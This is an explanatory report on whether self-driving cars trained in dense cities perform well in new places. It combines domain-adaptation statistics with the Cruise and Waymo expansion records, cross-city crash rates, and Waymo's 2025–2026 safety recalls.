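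The last term, λ, is the lowest total error any single rule can achieve, adding its error rates in the two places. Suppose 10% of scenes look identical in two cities but require opposite actions. Any rule will be wrong about each of those scenes in one city or the other, so λ is at least 10%. More practice in the first city can't reduce it. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) likewise notes that adaptation may fail even if the mix of inputs is identical, because no rule suits both places. Estimating λ usually requires some correct answers from the target, so a developer can't be sure it is small without collecting data there.

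One remedy is to include the city in the car's input. A single rule can then have the car keep left in London and right in Paris, and λ may fall almost to zero. But the situation "a junction in London" never occurs in Paris, so the developer has replaced a conflict between rules with a gap in coverage.

Missing and rare situations raise the divergence, and conflicting local rules raise λ. Excess caution affects the bound only if the evaluator counts needless slowing as an error. These bounds are for systems that sort inputs into two classes, so for driving they can help identify what can go wrong but can't be used to calculate a crash rate.

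They can also be too pessimistic, because they add a penalty that remains even when the source error is zero. Hanneke and Kpotufe give an example in which the target error is never more than twice the source error, yet under an older additive measure an error of 25% could remain. Their condition is that, for every rule the system might learn, the target error raised to a power ρ is at most a constant times the source error. With ρ = 1, halving the source error halves the limit on the target error. With ρ = 2 and a constant of 1, a source error of 0.01% still allows a target error of 1%. *Help Me Help You* (2024) shows that the coverage bound is a case of this condition, with ρ = 1 and the constant equal to the largest frequency ratio, the number C from above.

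### Reweighting results by situation

A tester who has recorded failures by situation can get a much better figure than 31% by reweighting. This means multiplying the failure rate measured in each situation by that situation's share in the new place, then adding the results. In the invented example, this gives the correct suburban rate of 2.1% before the car has driven there.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, say that testers can estimate reliability from tests organised by type of scenario if they account for frequencies both across and within the types. Frequencies within a type are easy to forget. For example, high-speed driving in the city might consist of short daylight trips on a ring road, while the suburb has unlit freeways. Splitting "high-speed" into smaller categories would help, but would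 leave fewer results in each.

There may be few results for some situations. If the city tests consist of 10,000 drives, each in one situation, about 100 are on high-speed roads. With 5 failures among those 100, the 95% confidence interval for the high-speed failure rate runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. The reweighted estimate for the suburb could then range from 0.8% to 4.6%, even if the tester knew the other two failure rates exactly.

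The tester also has to estimate the mix of situations in the new environment, usually from limited data. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes comparing a set of test scenarios with the expected operating conditions, using categories such as weather and road type. Because nobody knows the true mix, the method gives a range for how representative the tests are instead of a single number.

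The unit of measurement matters too. *VLADriveBench* (2026), a test of whether driving models' actions match their stated reasoning, averages its results over each metre of road. If it averaged over time steps, a ten-second stop at a red light would count five times as much as two seconds of cruising. The unit also affects reweighting. If a car drives 40% of its suburban miles at 60 miles per hour and the rest at 20, it spends only 18% of its driving time at the higher speed. The shares used to reweight a failure rate must therefore be in the same unit as the rate, whether miles or minutes.

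### How much a clean record proves

Often there are no failures to reweight. A car that has never failed on a high-speed road may still have a true failure rate above zero there. If that rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is above about 30.

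Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch and colleagues, 1995) credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the results were compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100.

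If a car has driven 100,000 miles without a failure, the rule gives an upper limit of 3 failures per 100,000 miles in the same mix of driving. If only 1,000 of those miles were at high speed, the limit for high-speed driving is about 3 per 1,000 miles, a hundred times higher. In the invented suburb, where 40% of miles are at high speed, high-speed driving alone could then cause up to 1.2 failures per 1,000 miles driven.

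To bring the upper limit on its high-speed failure rate down to 3 in 100,000 miles, the car needs to drive 100,000 high-speed miles without a failure. Only 1% of its city miles are at high speed, so collecting them there would take 10 million miles of driving, forty times the 250,000 needed in the easier suburb.

The mileage needed for testing becomes enormous when the failures being measured are deaths. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the 2013 American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If high-speed driving made up 1% of the miles driven in a city, showing the same for high-speed driving alone would take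 27.5 billion total miles there.

### Miles as independent trials

These calculations treat each mile as an independent trial with the same chance of failure, but real failures can cluster. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, point out that a sudden change in driving conditions can lead a car to make several mistakes in a row. In the model they use, every mile has the same overall chance of failure, but a failure on one mile is followed by a failure on the next with probability λ (unrelated to the λ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound).

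When failures are rare, a clean record of n miles limits the failure rate to about 3/(n × (1 − λ)). If λ is 0.9, so that a run of failures lasts ten miles on average, 1,000 clean miles show only that the car fails on fewer than about 3 miles in 100. The ordinary rule would give 3 in 1,000, which is still about the right limit for new runs of failures. This clustering matters less for rare crashes, because an incident is unlikely to continue into the next mile. But 1,000 miles on the same short stretch of freeway are still poor evidence about other freeways.

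Salako and Zhao also consider an assessor who isn't sure that the trials are independent and makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with what they know. If the car can't be assumed faultless, a very long clean record eventually lowers this assessor's confidence, because the tests may have been unusually easy or the testers may have missed failures. The assessor can be more confident after a few isolated failures than after none.

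The failure rate may not stay constant either. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) argues that insurers should treat each software release as a sudden change in risk and shouldn't treat a mile in Phoenix as interchangeable with a mile in Miami. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes a message from the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who accepts that assuming an unchanging car and environment is "normally wrong" but still finds the calculation useful as a best case. If the evidence can't support a safety claim even when every mile counts, the claim is too strong.

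### When the new place is probably no worse

An assessor may have good reason to think that the new environment is no worse for the car than the old one. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculate how much difference that belief makes. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident before any road tests that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. After the car drives 69 million miles in City A without a fatality, the assessor can be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers there.

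If the assessor is certain that City B is no worse, the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million clean miles in B, and at 80% it needs about 170 million, far more than in A. A small doubt about B adds so many miles because the method uses the worst case compatible with the assessor's beliefs. After a certain point, more clean miles in A increase the number required in B, because they strengthen the possibility that the car is extremely safe in A but not in B.

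Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply a similar method to the move from winter to summer driving in one city. In their example, 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer scenarios are adverse, so they assign 90% confidence to summer being no worse. This lets 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. But counting adverse scenarios works only if they are the ones in which this car tends to fail. In the invented example, an assessor who classed dense streets as adverse would find them in 70% of city driving and 5% of suburban driving, and would be confident in sending the car to the suburbs, where it fails 2.7 times as often as in the city.

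## How did robotaxis fare when they moved from one city to another?

Cruise and Waymo introduced driverless taxis to new cities in nearly opposite orders. Cruise began in San Francisco and then opened in Austin and a suburb of Phoenix. Waymo began in the Phoenix suburbs, expanded to San Francisco, and had reached 15 American cities by September 2026. Their histories are the closest thing to a real-world test of whether a car should learn on the hardest streets first, although neither company intended one.

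### Cruise starts with the hard city

According to DeBord, Vogt explained Cruise's choice in 2017 by writing that its cars met challenging situations in San Francisco "up to 46 times more often" than cars did in other test areas. He conceded that starting in the suburbs might make sense if dense areas were only about 20% harder. The figure of 46 is the top of a wide range. In the counts Government Technology published, Cruise's cars had to pass in the opposing lane about 25 times as often in San Francisco as in the Phoenix suburbs, but dealt with lane changes only about 5 times as often (772 against 143 per 1,000 miles).

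Vogt was counting situations that are more common in San Francisco. The coverage bound for a move from there to Phoenix depends instead on situations that are more common in Phoenix, which probably include fast roads. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined federal crash reports for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Of 41 driverless Cruise crashes that might have merited a police report, 36 happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less. Waymo, which did more than half of its driverless driving in Phoenix, had 31 of its 64 such crashes on those roads. These are counts of crashes rather than miles driven, but they suggest that Cruise's cars had little practice on faster roads.

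In September 2022, Vogt promised that Cruise would offer driverless rides in Phoenix and Austin within 90 days (Wessling, 2022, *Cruise expanding robotaxi service to 2 more cities*). Cruise had 70 driverless taxis in San Francisco at the time. The new rides began that December. Vogt said Cruise went from having no maps, chargers or test vehicles in Austin to running a driverless service there in about 90 days (The Robot Report, 2022).

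Vogt credited machine learning. He said that moving to a new city mostly meant collecting data and retraining the models, and that the cars met Cruise's performance targets there within weeks. This gives some support to the training claim, that practice in the hard city prepares a car for easier ones, but Vogt was Cruise's chief executive and gave no figures. The retraining also suggests that practice in San Francisco hadn't fully prepared the cars. Vogt added that the system then drove better in San Francisco too. If so, either the models learned something in the easier cities that applied to the harder one, or the extra data helped everywhere.

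Part of the difference between the ninety days and the years Cruise spent in San Francisco was the time it took to get approvals. According to Wessling, Cruise needed 33 months to get all its approvals for San Francisco and three weeks for the next locations.

The new services were also tiny. Cruise completed ten public rides in Austin on the first night and two in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb. The Austin cars ran from 10 p.m. to 5:30 a.m., Wednesday to Sunday, and the Chandler cars ran in parts of the suburb from 7 p.m. to 2 a.m. on weekdays. How easy those hours are depends on who is driving. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are 2 to 5 times the average on weekdays and up to 6 times at weekends, because of fatigue, darkness and drinking. A driverless car doesn't get tired or drunk. It still has to avoid people who are, but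 there are far fewer people on the road than at rush hour.

Cruise had not mastered San Francisco when it expanded to Austin. Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) says the city received reports of 92 incidents involving Cruise vehicles in the second half of 2022, while the company was preparing to expand. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who tried the service, found that it avoided many of the city's restaurant, museum and hotel areas. The move to Austin therefore tested what a car learns from partial experience of a hard city.

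Cruise (2023) reported that its cars had driven nearly all of their first million driverless miles in San Francisco, and said that this experience would give them a "head start" elsewhere. Scientific American's *'Robo-Taxi Takeover' Hits Speed Bumps* (2023) reports that California suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, after one of its cars ran over a pedestrian whom another car had already hit. Cruise stopped driverless operation that month, about ten months after it opened in Austin, which left little time to test its claim. Teoh and colleagues counted 5 possibly reportable driverless crashes by Cruise in Austin, 1 in Phoenix and 32 in San Francisco. They could not calculate crash rates because they did not have Cruise's mileage in each city.

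### Waymo starts with the suburbs

Waymo took the route Vogt had argued against by choosing the Phoenix suburbs, which have wide streets and few pedestrians or cyclists. According to Full Stack Economics' *This map perfectly explains why Waymo hasn't expanded faster*, the company announced rides for ordinary customers there in 2017 but didn't launch a fully driverless service until October 2020, and then only in a small area.

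San Francisco required a lot more driving. Waymo (2022) says its cars covered more than 2.7 million miles in the city in one year with specialists behind the wheel who could take over at any time. In March 2022, the company gave employees their first rides there with nobody at the wheel, in an area that excluded downtown. Understanding AI's *Waymo’s next five cities are all in red states* (2025) reports that commercial service began in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, and in Austin and Atlanta in 2025.

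Expansion then sped up. Driverless testing began in Miami in November 2025, with Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando due to follow within weeks. On July 8, 2026, Waymo said it would remove the human supervisors from its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver (Holt, 2026, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*). Eight weeks later, it began opening service to the public in three of them, bringing the total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Las Vegas, the fourth, became the fifteenth city on September 14 (蕃新聞, 2026, *Waymo自駕計程車駛入拉斯維加斯 成美國第15座營運城市*).

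In San Francisco, about two years passed between the first driverless rides for employees and a commercial service. In San Diego, about two months passed between the announcement that the supervisors would leave and the first public riders. The shorter wait could be due to experience carrying over from city to city, but it could also be due to Waymo having more cars, more money and better AI models than it had in 2022. 蕃新聞 reports that the company raised $16 billion in February 2026.

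### Crash rates in five cities

Crash rates give some idea of whether a company was right to think it was ready when it launched in a city. Waymo publishes rates for five cities through June 2026, counting every crash that led to a reported injury while one of its cars was driving without a human driver. It also estimates how often human drivers would have had such crashes in the same parts of each city, adjusting for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. The rates below are per million miles. The 95% confidence intervals are calculated with Waymo's method from the number of crashes implied by each rate and mileage.

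| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's rate | 95% interval | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 0.42 to 0.74 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 0.50 to 0.87 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 0.66 to 1.12 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 0.26 to 0.93 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 0.33 to 1.67 | 6.44 |

Waymo's cars had lower injury-crash rates than human drivers in all five cities, from 65% lower in Los Angeles to 90% lower in San Francisco. Even the upper end of each uncertainty interval is well below the human rate. Waymo came late to Austin and Atlanta, and its rates there were 84% and 87% below the human ones, so the safety advantage it had in Phoenix and San Francisco carried over to these newer cities.

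Waymo's San Francisco rate would have been a decent prediction for the other four cities, since their rates are all within 30% of it. Adjusting for how dangerous each city is for human drivers would have made the prediction for Los Angeles much less accurate. Human drivers there have 63% fewer injury crashes per mile than in San Francisco. Lowering Waymo's San Francisco rate by the same proportion gives a prediction of 0.25 for Los Angeles, but the actual rate was 0.86, more than three times as high.

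From most to least dangerous for human drivers, the order is San Francisco, Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix. For Waymo, it is Los Angeles, Atlanta, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin. The Spearman rank correlation between the two orders is only 0.1, so how dangerous a city is for human drivers, relative to the other four, barely predicts how dangerous it is for Waymo.

With five cities, though, a rank correlation is very imprecise. Two unrelated rankings would show a correlation of 0.1 or more nearly half the time, and even a correlation of 0.9 would fail the usual test of significance. The ranking of cities by Waymo's injury crash rate is also uncertain, because Waymo had only about 11 injury crashes in Austin and 7 in Atlanta. If its true rate were the same in all five cities, chance would produce differences at least as large as those observed about one time in five.

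The crash counts are more informative than the ranks. If Waymo had cut the human rate by the same 82% in every city, it would have had about 99 injury crashes in San Francisco and 30 in Los Angeles. It had about 55 and 58. Chance can't plausibly explain that mismatch, so the counts are much stronger evidence than the correlation of 0.1 that a city's difficulty for human drivers is a poor guide to its difficulty for Waymo.

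The ranking of cities for human drivers also depends on which crashes are counted. Waymo reports separate rates for crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle. By that measure, Atlanta is the most dangerous of the five cities for human drivers and Los Angeles the least, while San Francisco drops to third. Waymo's own rate is lowest in Atlanta, at 0.23, and highest in San Francisco, at 0.32, and the rank correlation between its rates and the human rates is −0.6. Waymo's Atlanta rate is based on only about two crashes.

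### What the rates leave out

The crash rates include crashes that other drivers caused, so a city's rate depends partly on how other people drive. Of roughly 180 injury crashes across the five cities, 88 were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. Waymo doesn't say how often its car was the one in front, but in an earlier, smaller sample, Teoh and colleagues found that another vehicle had run into the Waymo in 13 of 15 two-vehicle crashes of this type. They judged Waymo's car to be a likely or possible main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes in that sample. A higher rate in Los Angeles could therefore mean that Waymo's cars drive worse there, or that more people there follow too closely.

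Nearly half of the Waymos in Teoh and colleagues' sample had nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure and complicates the comparison with human drivers. Waymo replies that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes, and an airbag inflates whether or not anyone is in the seat. That is a good answer for the overall comparison, but empty cars could still distort comparisons between cities if Waymos spend more time empty in one city than in another.

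The human crash rates also aren't adjusted for time of day, although the share of driving done overnight is four times as high for Waymo's fleet as for human drivers. This probably makes Waymo look worse than it should. In *Not All Miles are Equal*, Waymo compared 127 million of its miles with human driving at the same times and places, and its crash rates were lower in every time window it studied.

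The published rates cover only surface streets because, Waymo says, it has too few freeway miles to compare. None of the ten cities it opened in 2026 is among the five with published rates. Those ten would be the best test of whether cars with plenty of big-city experience do well somewhere new, but their rates won't be reliable until the cars have driven many more miles there.

### The IIHS comparison

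Teoh and colleagues provide a check from outside the company. Crash counts for robotaxis and human drivers are hard to compare because robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contact, while people often don't report real crashes. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies and kept the 22% that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. These included 64 crashes involving driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers compared these with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas. Again, the rates are per million miles and exclude freeways.

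| City | Waymo's rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers'. The reductions in Phoenix and Los Angeles are close to the 71% and 65% in Waymo's own injury figures, which is reassuring because the methods are so different. The Austin result comes from 2 crashes in 555,000 miles and is consistent with a true rate from 0.4 to 13 per million miles. Half a million miles in a new city is therefore too few to show whether a robotaxi is safer than human drivers there or much more dangerous.

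The two sources disagree about San Francisco. Its crash rate for human drivers is the highest of the five cities in Waymo's figures but the lowest of the four in the IIHS study. One reason is that Arizona counts crashes with $300 of damage as reportable, while California and Texas start at $1,000, which raises the human rate in Phoenix. But San Francisco still has the lowest rate when Teoh and colleagues count only injury crashes. They find 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's figure for human drivers there is 6.71. Adjusting for unreported crashes as Waymo does would raise the 1.27 only to about 1.9.

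Most of the remaining gap probably comes from where the people were driving. The IIHS study uses the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its own cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues consider the wider area a reasonable comparison, but Waymo's method seems fairer for San Francisco because its cars drove mostly in the dense city, so the 35% is probably too low. How hard San Francisco is to drive in also depends on the area measured, since people driving across the wider region have fewer police-reported crashes per mile than people around Phoenix.

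The IIHS study gives no more support than Waymo's data to the idea that cities rank in the same order of difficulty for human drivers and Waymo. The rank correlation between the study's human and Waymo crash rates is −0.8, although that depends heavily on the two Austin crashes. The study also cautions that its results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies.

### Why this isn't a clean experiment

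Even perfect crash rates couldn't show how much of Waymo's performance came from driving in a hard city, because the company had years of suburban driving before it removed the drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's *Expanding our testing in San Francisco* (2021) also mentions tests in dozens of cities over the preceding decade. Waymo credits transfer in both directions, and it may be right. It says in *Cities, freeways, airports* that lessons from the suburbs helped it remove the human driver in San Francisco about a year after it stepped up operations there, and that experience on dense streets later helped its cars in downtown Phoenix.

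Waymo's software also changed over time. Its published rates combine all releases, and it accumulated its miles at different times in different cities. In the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.53 in 2023 to 0.96 in 2024 in Phoenix, and from 2.44 to 1.41 in San Francisco. Each rate is based on 6 to 20 crashes, so part of the fall could be due to chance. Nearly all of the Los Angeles miles date from 2024, so comparing Los Angeles with Phoenix partly compares newer software with older software.

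Sensors and vehicles are changing too. ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026) describes how Waymo is introducing the Ojai, a van with its sixth-generation driving system, alongside the older Jaguars. Las Vegas is one of the first cities where most of the fleet will be Ojais. If the crash rate there is unusual, it will be hard to tell whether the city or the new vehicle is responsible.

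Launches also tend to begin in part of a city, with access widening later. Chen (2026), in *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas*, reports that the first rides in Las Vegas were only around the Strip, the main street of hotels and casinos. Anyone in San Diego and Tampa could use the service from October 14, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), and Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, describes a single week of expansion later that month. Early crash rates from a new city therefore apply to the area where the company chose to start, and perhaps to the easiest hours.

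A company's own safety standards can also make crash rates similar across its cities. Before each release, Waymo builds a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to drive without a human. If it opens a city only once its tests there meet the same standard as everywhere else, crash rates would be similar even if nothing had transferred and each city had needed a year of new work. The similar rates in the five cities therefore don't show how much of the work Waymo had to repeat.

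Law and business influenced which cities Waymo entered and when. The five cities Waymo announced in November 2025 were all in Texas and Florida, where state law is favourable to driverless cars. Waymo had been testing in Washington, DC, for months with safety drivers, but the law there gave it no clear way to launch, and New York law required a person to keep a hand on the wheel. *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (Campbell, 2026) reported California's approval on August 14, less than three weeks before the San Diego service began to admit riders. The short wait suggests the permit was one of the last things Waymo needed.

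Waymo moved towards dense areas for commercial reasons. Full Stack Economics argues that the Phoenix suburbs were a poor market because nearly everyone there has a car and customers live far apart, so Waymo had to move to harder streets whether or not it learned more there. Cruise and Waymo were both heading for city centres, and there are few recorded cases of a company choosing a city because it would be a good test. Boston and New York are dense, old and cold in winter, and might have been better tests than a fourth city in Texas. Waymo did some testing in both, but it could not legally remove the drivers.

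### What Waymo checks before it opens a city

Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready*, which announced the five Texas and Florida cities, describes the procedure the company follows in every new city. Engineers compare the cars' driving there with "a proven baseline", look for anything peculiar to the city, and adjust the software where needed. Waymo says these local peculiarities are "becoming fewer with every city". The procedure starts with people in the cars. When Waymo announced plans for Germany in August 2026, Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reported that the company would begin by mapping streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel.

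Waymo seems to trust the training claim strongly, since it brings the same driving system to each city and expects to change little. It seems to trust the prediction claim less, because it still compares the cars' driving with a baseline in each new city. Waymo would do some of this checking anyway, as the cars need maps and regulators may ask for evidence. But those reasons don't explain why it looks for local peculiarities and still expects to find some.

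The local check covers too few miles to show whether a car has fewer severe crashes than human drivers. In Waymo's data, for every million miles they drive, people have 0.10 to 0.39 crashes that cause serious injury or death, depending on the city. By the rule of three, a car would need to drive about 8 million miles without such a crash to show that it was safer than people in the most dangerous of the five cities, and 30 million in the least dangerous. Even in San Francisco, Waymo reported only 2.7 million miles with specialists in the year before it removed them. Simulation and near misses can add evidence, but much of Waymo's confidence about rare, severe crashes in a new city has to come from its record elsewhere.

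Waymo argues that good results after launch build confidence that its safety process "will yield similar safety impact results" in new areas. That process includes local testing and fixes. The record so far supports Waymo's prediction fairly well, at least in the five cities with published rates. It is much weaker evidence that a car could safely go straight from San Francisco to somewhere quieter without those steps, because Waymo hasn't expanded that way.

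Waymo's claim that local peculiarities are becoming fewer is plausible, but its announcement doesn't give a number for any city. Waymo also credits accumulated experience, which is different from experience of the hardest city. A car that has driven in ten cities has probably met most of what the eleventh contains, even if none of the ten was especially difficult. The newer cities may also need fewer changes partly because they resemble the older ones. The New York Times' *Stuck on the Streets of San Francisco in a Driverless Car* (2022) predicted that driverless services would spread across the Sun Belt, the warm southern part of the United States, because snow is rare there and regulators are friendly. Most of Waymo's 15 cities are in that region, so a decline in local adjustments there is only weak evidence about how many Boston would need.

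## Which driving failures did experience in dense cities not prevent?

By the autumn of 2025, Waymo had been driving in San Francisco for years. Over the next fourteen months, its cars drove past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes, and they blocked junctions in San Francisco itself when the power went out. Most human drivers would find these situations easy. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Henry Liu, who heads the University of Michigan's centre for transportation technology, estimates that "like 95%" of self-driving crashes and disengagements happen in situations that are routine for humans. His estimate is offhand, but it fits the cases below.

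A failure that dense-city experience didn't prevent has four possible explanations. The situation may never have occurred in the city. It may have occurred there too rarely to reveal the weakness. The correct action may have been different from the one that usually works in the city. Or the situation may have been common in the city, but the car hadn't mastered it there either, in which case the problem isn't one of transfer.

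Waymo reported most of these failures as safety recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Waymo owns its cars, so in a recall it changes their software or restricts where they drive. The counts below include every car with the affected software, even if few of them failed. The counts come from Waymo's federal filings, except those for November 2026, which come from accounts of those filings and notices in Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and in the Chinese outlet 界面新闻's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026).

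| Failure | Filed | Cars covered | What Waymo changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | Software |
| Entering floodwater on faster roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | When and where cars drive |
| Entering freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | Software and operations |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | No freeway driving for now |
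| Not staying stopped for police | November 2026 | 4,488 | Software |

The power cut didn't lead to a recall, but California's utilities regulator asked Waymo to explain it.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* To prepare, the company had supplemented its city experience with artificial scenarios that varied the car's behaviour, other drivers' actions and the surroundings, as *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes. It also worked out protocols with the California Highway Patrol.

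The first recorded problems came five months after the launch. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists six events in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19, in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into lanes with active construction. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger who said the car "started freaking out" as it approached a merge.

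Twelve of those 13 events happened on two days. Several cars with the same software probably reached the same closures and made the same mistake, so the 13 events may amount to only a few independent failures.

Waymo says the software gave too much weight to avoiding some other freeway hazard "and/or" didn't recognise the construction zone. If it misjudged the other hazard, the car faced a trade-off that city streets don't present in the same form. If it didn't recognise the construction zone, that is harder to reconcile with the idea that city experience carries over, because dense cities are full of cones. In that case, either the car's ability to recognise cones didn't extend to how they look at freeway speed, or it was never as good as it seemed.

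Waymo restricted freeway driving in May and wrote software to address both possible causes. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards, and slow the car if it might already be inside one. All the cars had it by June 29. According to the November filing, as Rivers reports it, eight more closed-lane incidents followed between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. The update therefore didn't solve the problem, but it's unclear whether it reduced the rate of incidents, because the filings don't give freeway mileage.

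Three of the cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame on November 5 (date from Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). A day later, according to Rivers, another Waymo met a traffic break, in which police slow all the lanes of a freeway by driving in front of the traffic. The car tried to overtake and briefly used the shoulder before police blocked its way. The most likely explanation for this failure is that the dense city didn't have traffic breaks, which are a freeway manoeuvre. But this is a single incident, and the rule to stay behind police who are controlling traffic applies in cities too.

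California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. The DMV cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for public service and for driverless testing (MyNewsLA, 2026, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*). Waymo responded by stopping freeway trips everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the only areas outside California that had them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

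Pausing in Miami because of incidents near San Francisco makes sense when the cars share their software, since a fault in one place is good evidence of the same fault elsewhere. This holds even when success in one place is only weak evidence that the cars will do well in others.

Freeway driving was not simply easier than city driving for Waymo's cars. The cars handled thousands of crosswalks a day, and freeways have no crosswalks or cross-traffic. But Waymo had mostly driven on urban streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, according to Liu in Zipper's article.

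### Stopped school buses

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars stopped, or began to stop, for school buses with flashing lights, but then drove on too early. This failure was more complicated than the one in the invented example at the start, where cars that had practised in a city centre did badly in a suburb with school buses because they had never encountered one.

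Waymo's software had a feature to keep the car from getting in the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The feature had been there for some time without causing this problem. In a release dated August 20, 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend. After that change, the software could calculate that a car waiting beside a school bus was holding the bus up, and make the car move on to clear the way.

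This is best explained as a conflict between rules. Getting out of the way is sensible when a city bus is trying to pull out, but illegal and dangerous when a school bus is letting children off. More practice around city buses wouldn't have taught the difference and might have reinforced the wrong habit. The filing doesn't name the cities where the events happened, so we can't tell from it whether school buses were also rare where Waymo did most of its driving.

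The first known event was on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then passed it. Waymo knew of 12 citations between September 25 and November 14, and of no collisions. It installed a fix on all the cars between November 5 and 17.

A year later, the conflict between rules no longer seems to be the whole explanation. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report, says that NHTSA has opened an inquiry into whether the update failed, and that most of the violations happened after Waymo deployed it. The fix may have been incomplete, or the cars may also pass school buses for some other reason. Waymo's filing gives some support to the second possibility, because its engineers found the fault while investigating "increased rates" of passing stopped buses, which suggests that the cars were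 already passing some before the increase.

### Floodwater on a 40-mph road

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and kept going. Waymo says the defect is limited to "higher speed roadways".

The sensors worked, and the mistake was in what the car did next. The restriction to faster roads suggests that the car's response to water depended on the kind of road, although Waymo doesn't explain why. A plausible reason is that stopping suddenly on a fast road is dangerous, so the software needs higher confidence before doing it. That would resemble the trade-off on freeways. Dense streets with low speed limits give a car little practice at this trade-off.

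Flooded fast roads were probably rare or absent where Waymo learned to drive, but the filing doesn't show which. The company knew about them, though. In January, more than three months before the event that led to the recall, Zipper had listed driving into floodwater among robotaxis' mistakes.

Waymo's first remedy was to keep cars away from such roads. On the day of the incident it tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps, and it told NHTSA that it was still developing a final remedy. *Waymo suspends freeway driving amid safety concerns* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that a month later the company stopped service in Atlanta and San Antonio over concerns about flooded roads. Keeping cars away may well be the safest response, but it shrinks the operational design domain and doesn't make the car better at handling floods. It also restricts service more in cities where heavy rain is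 common.

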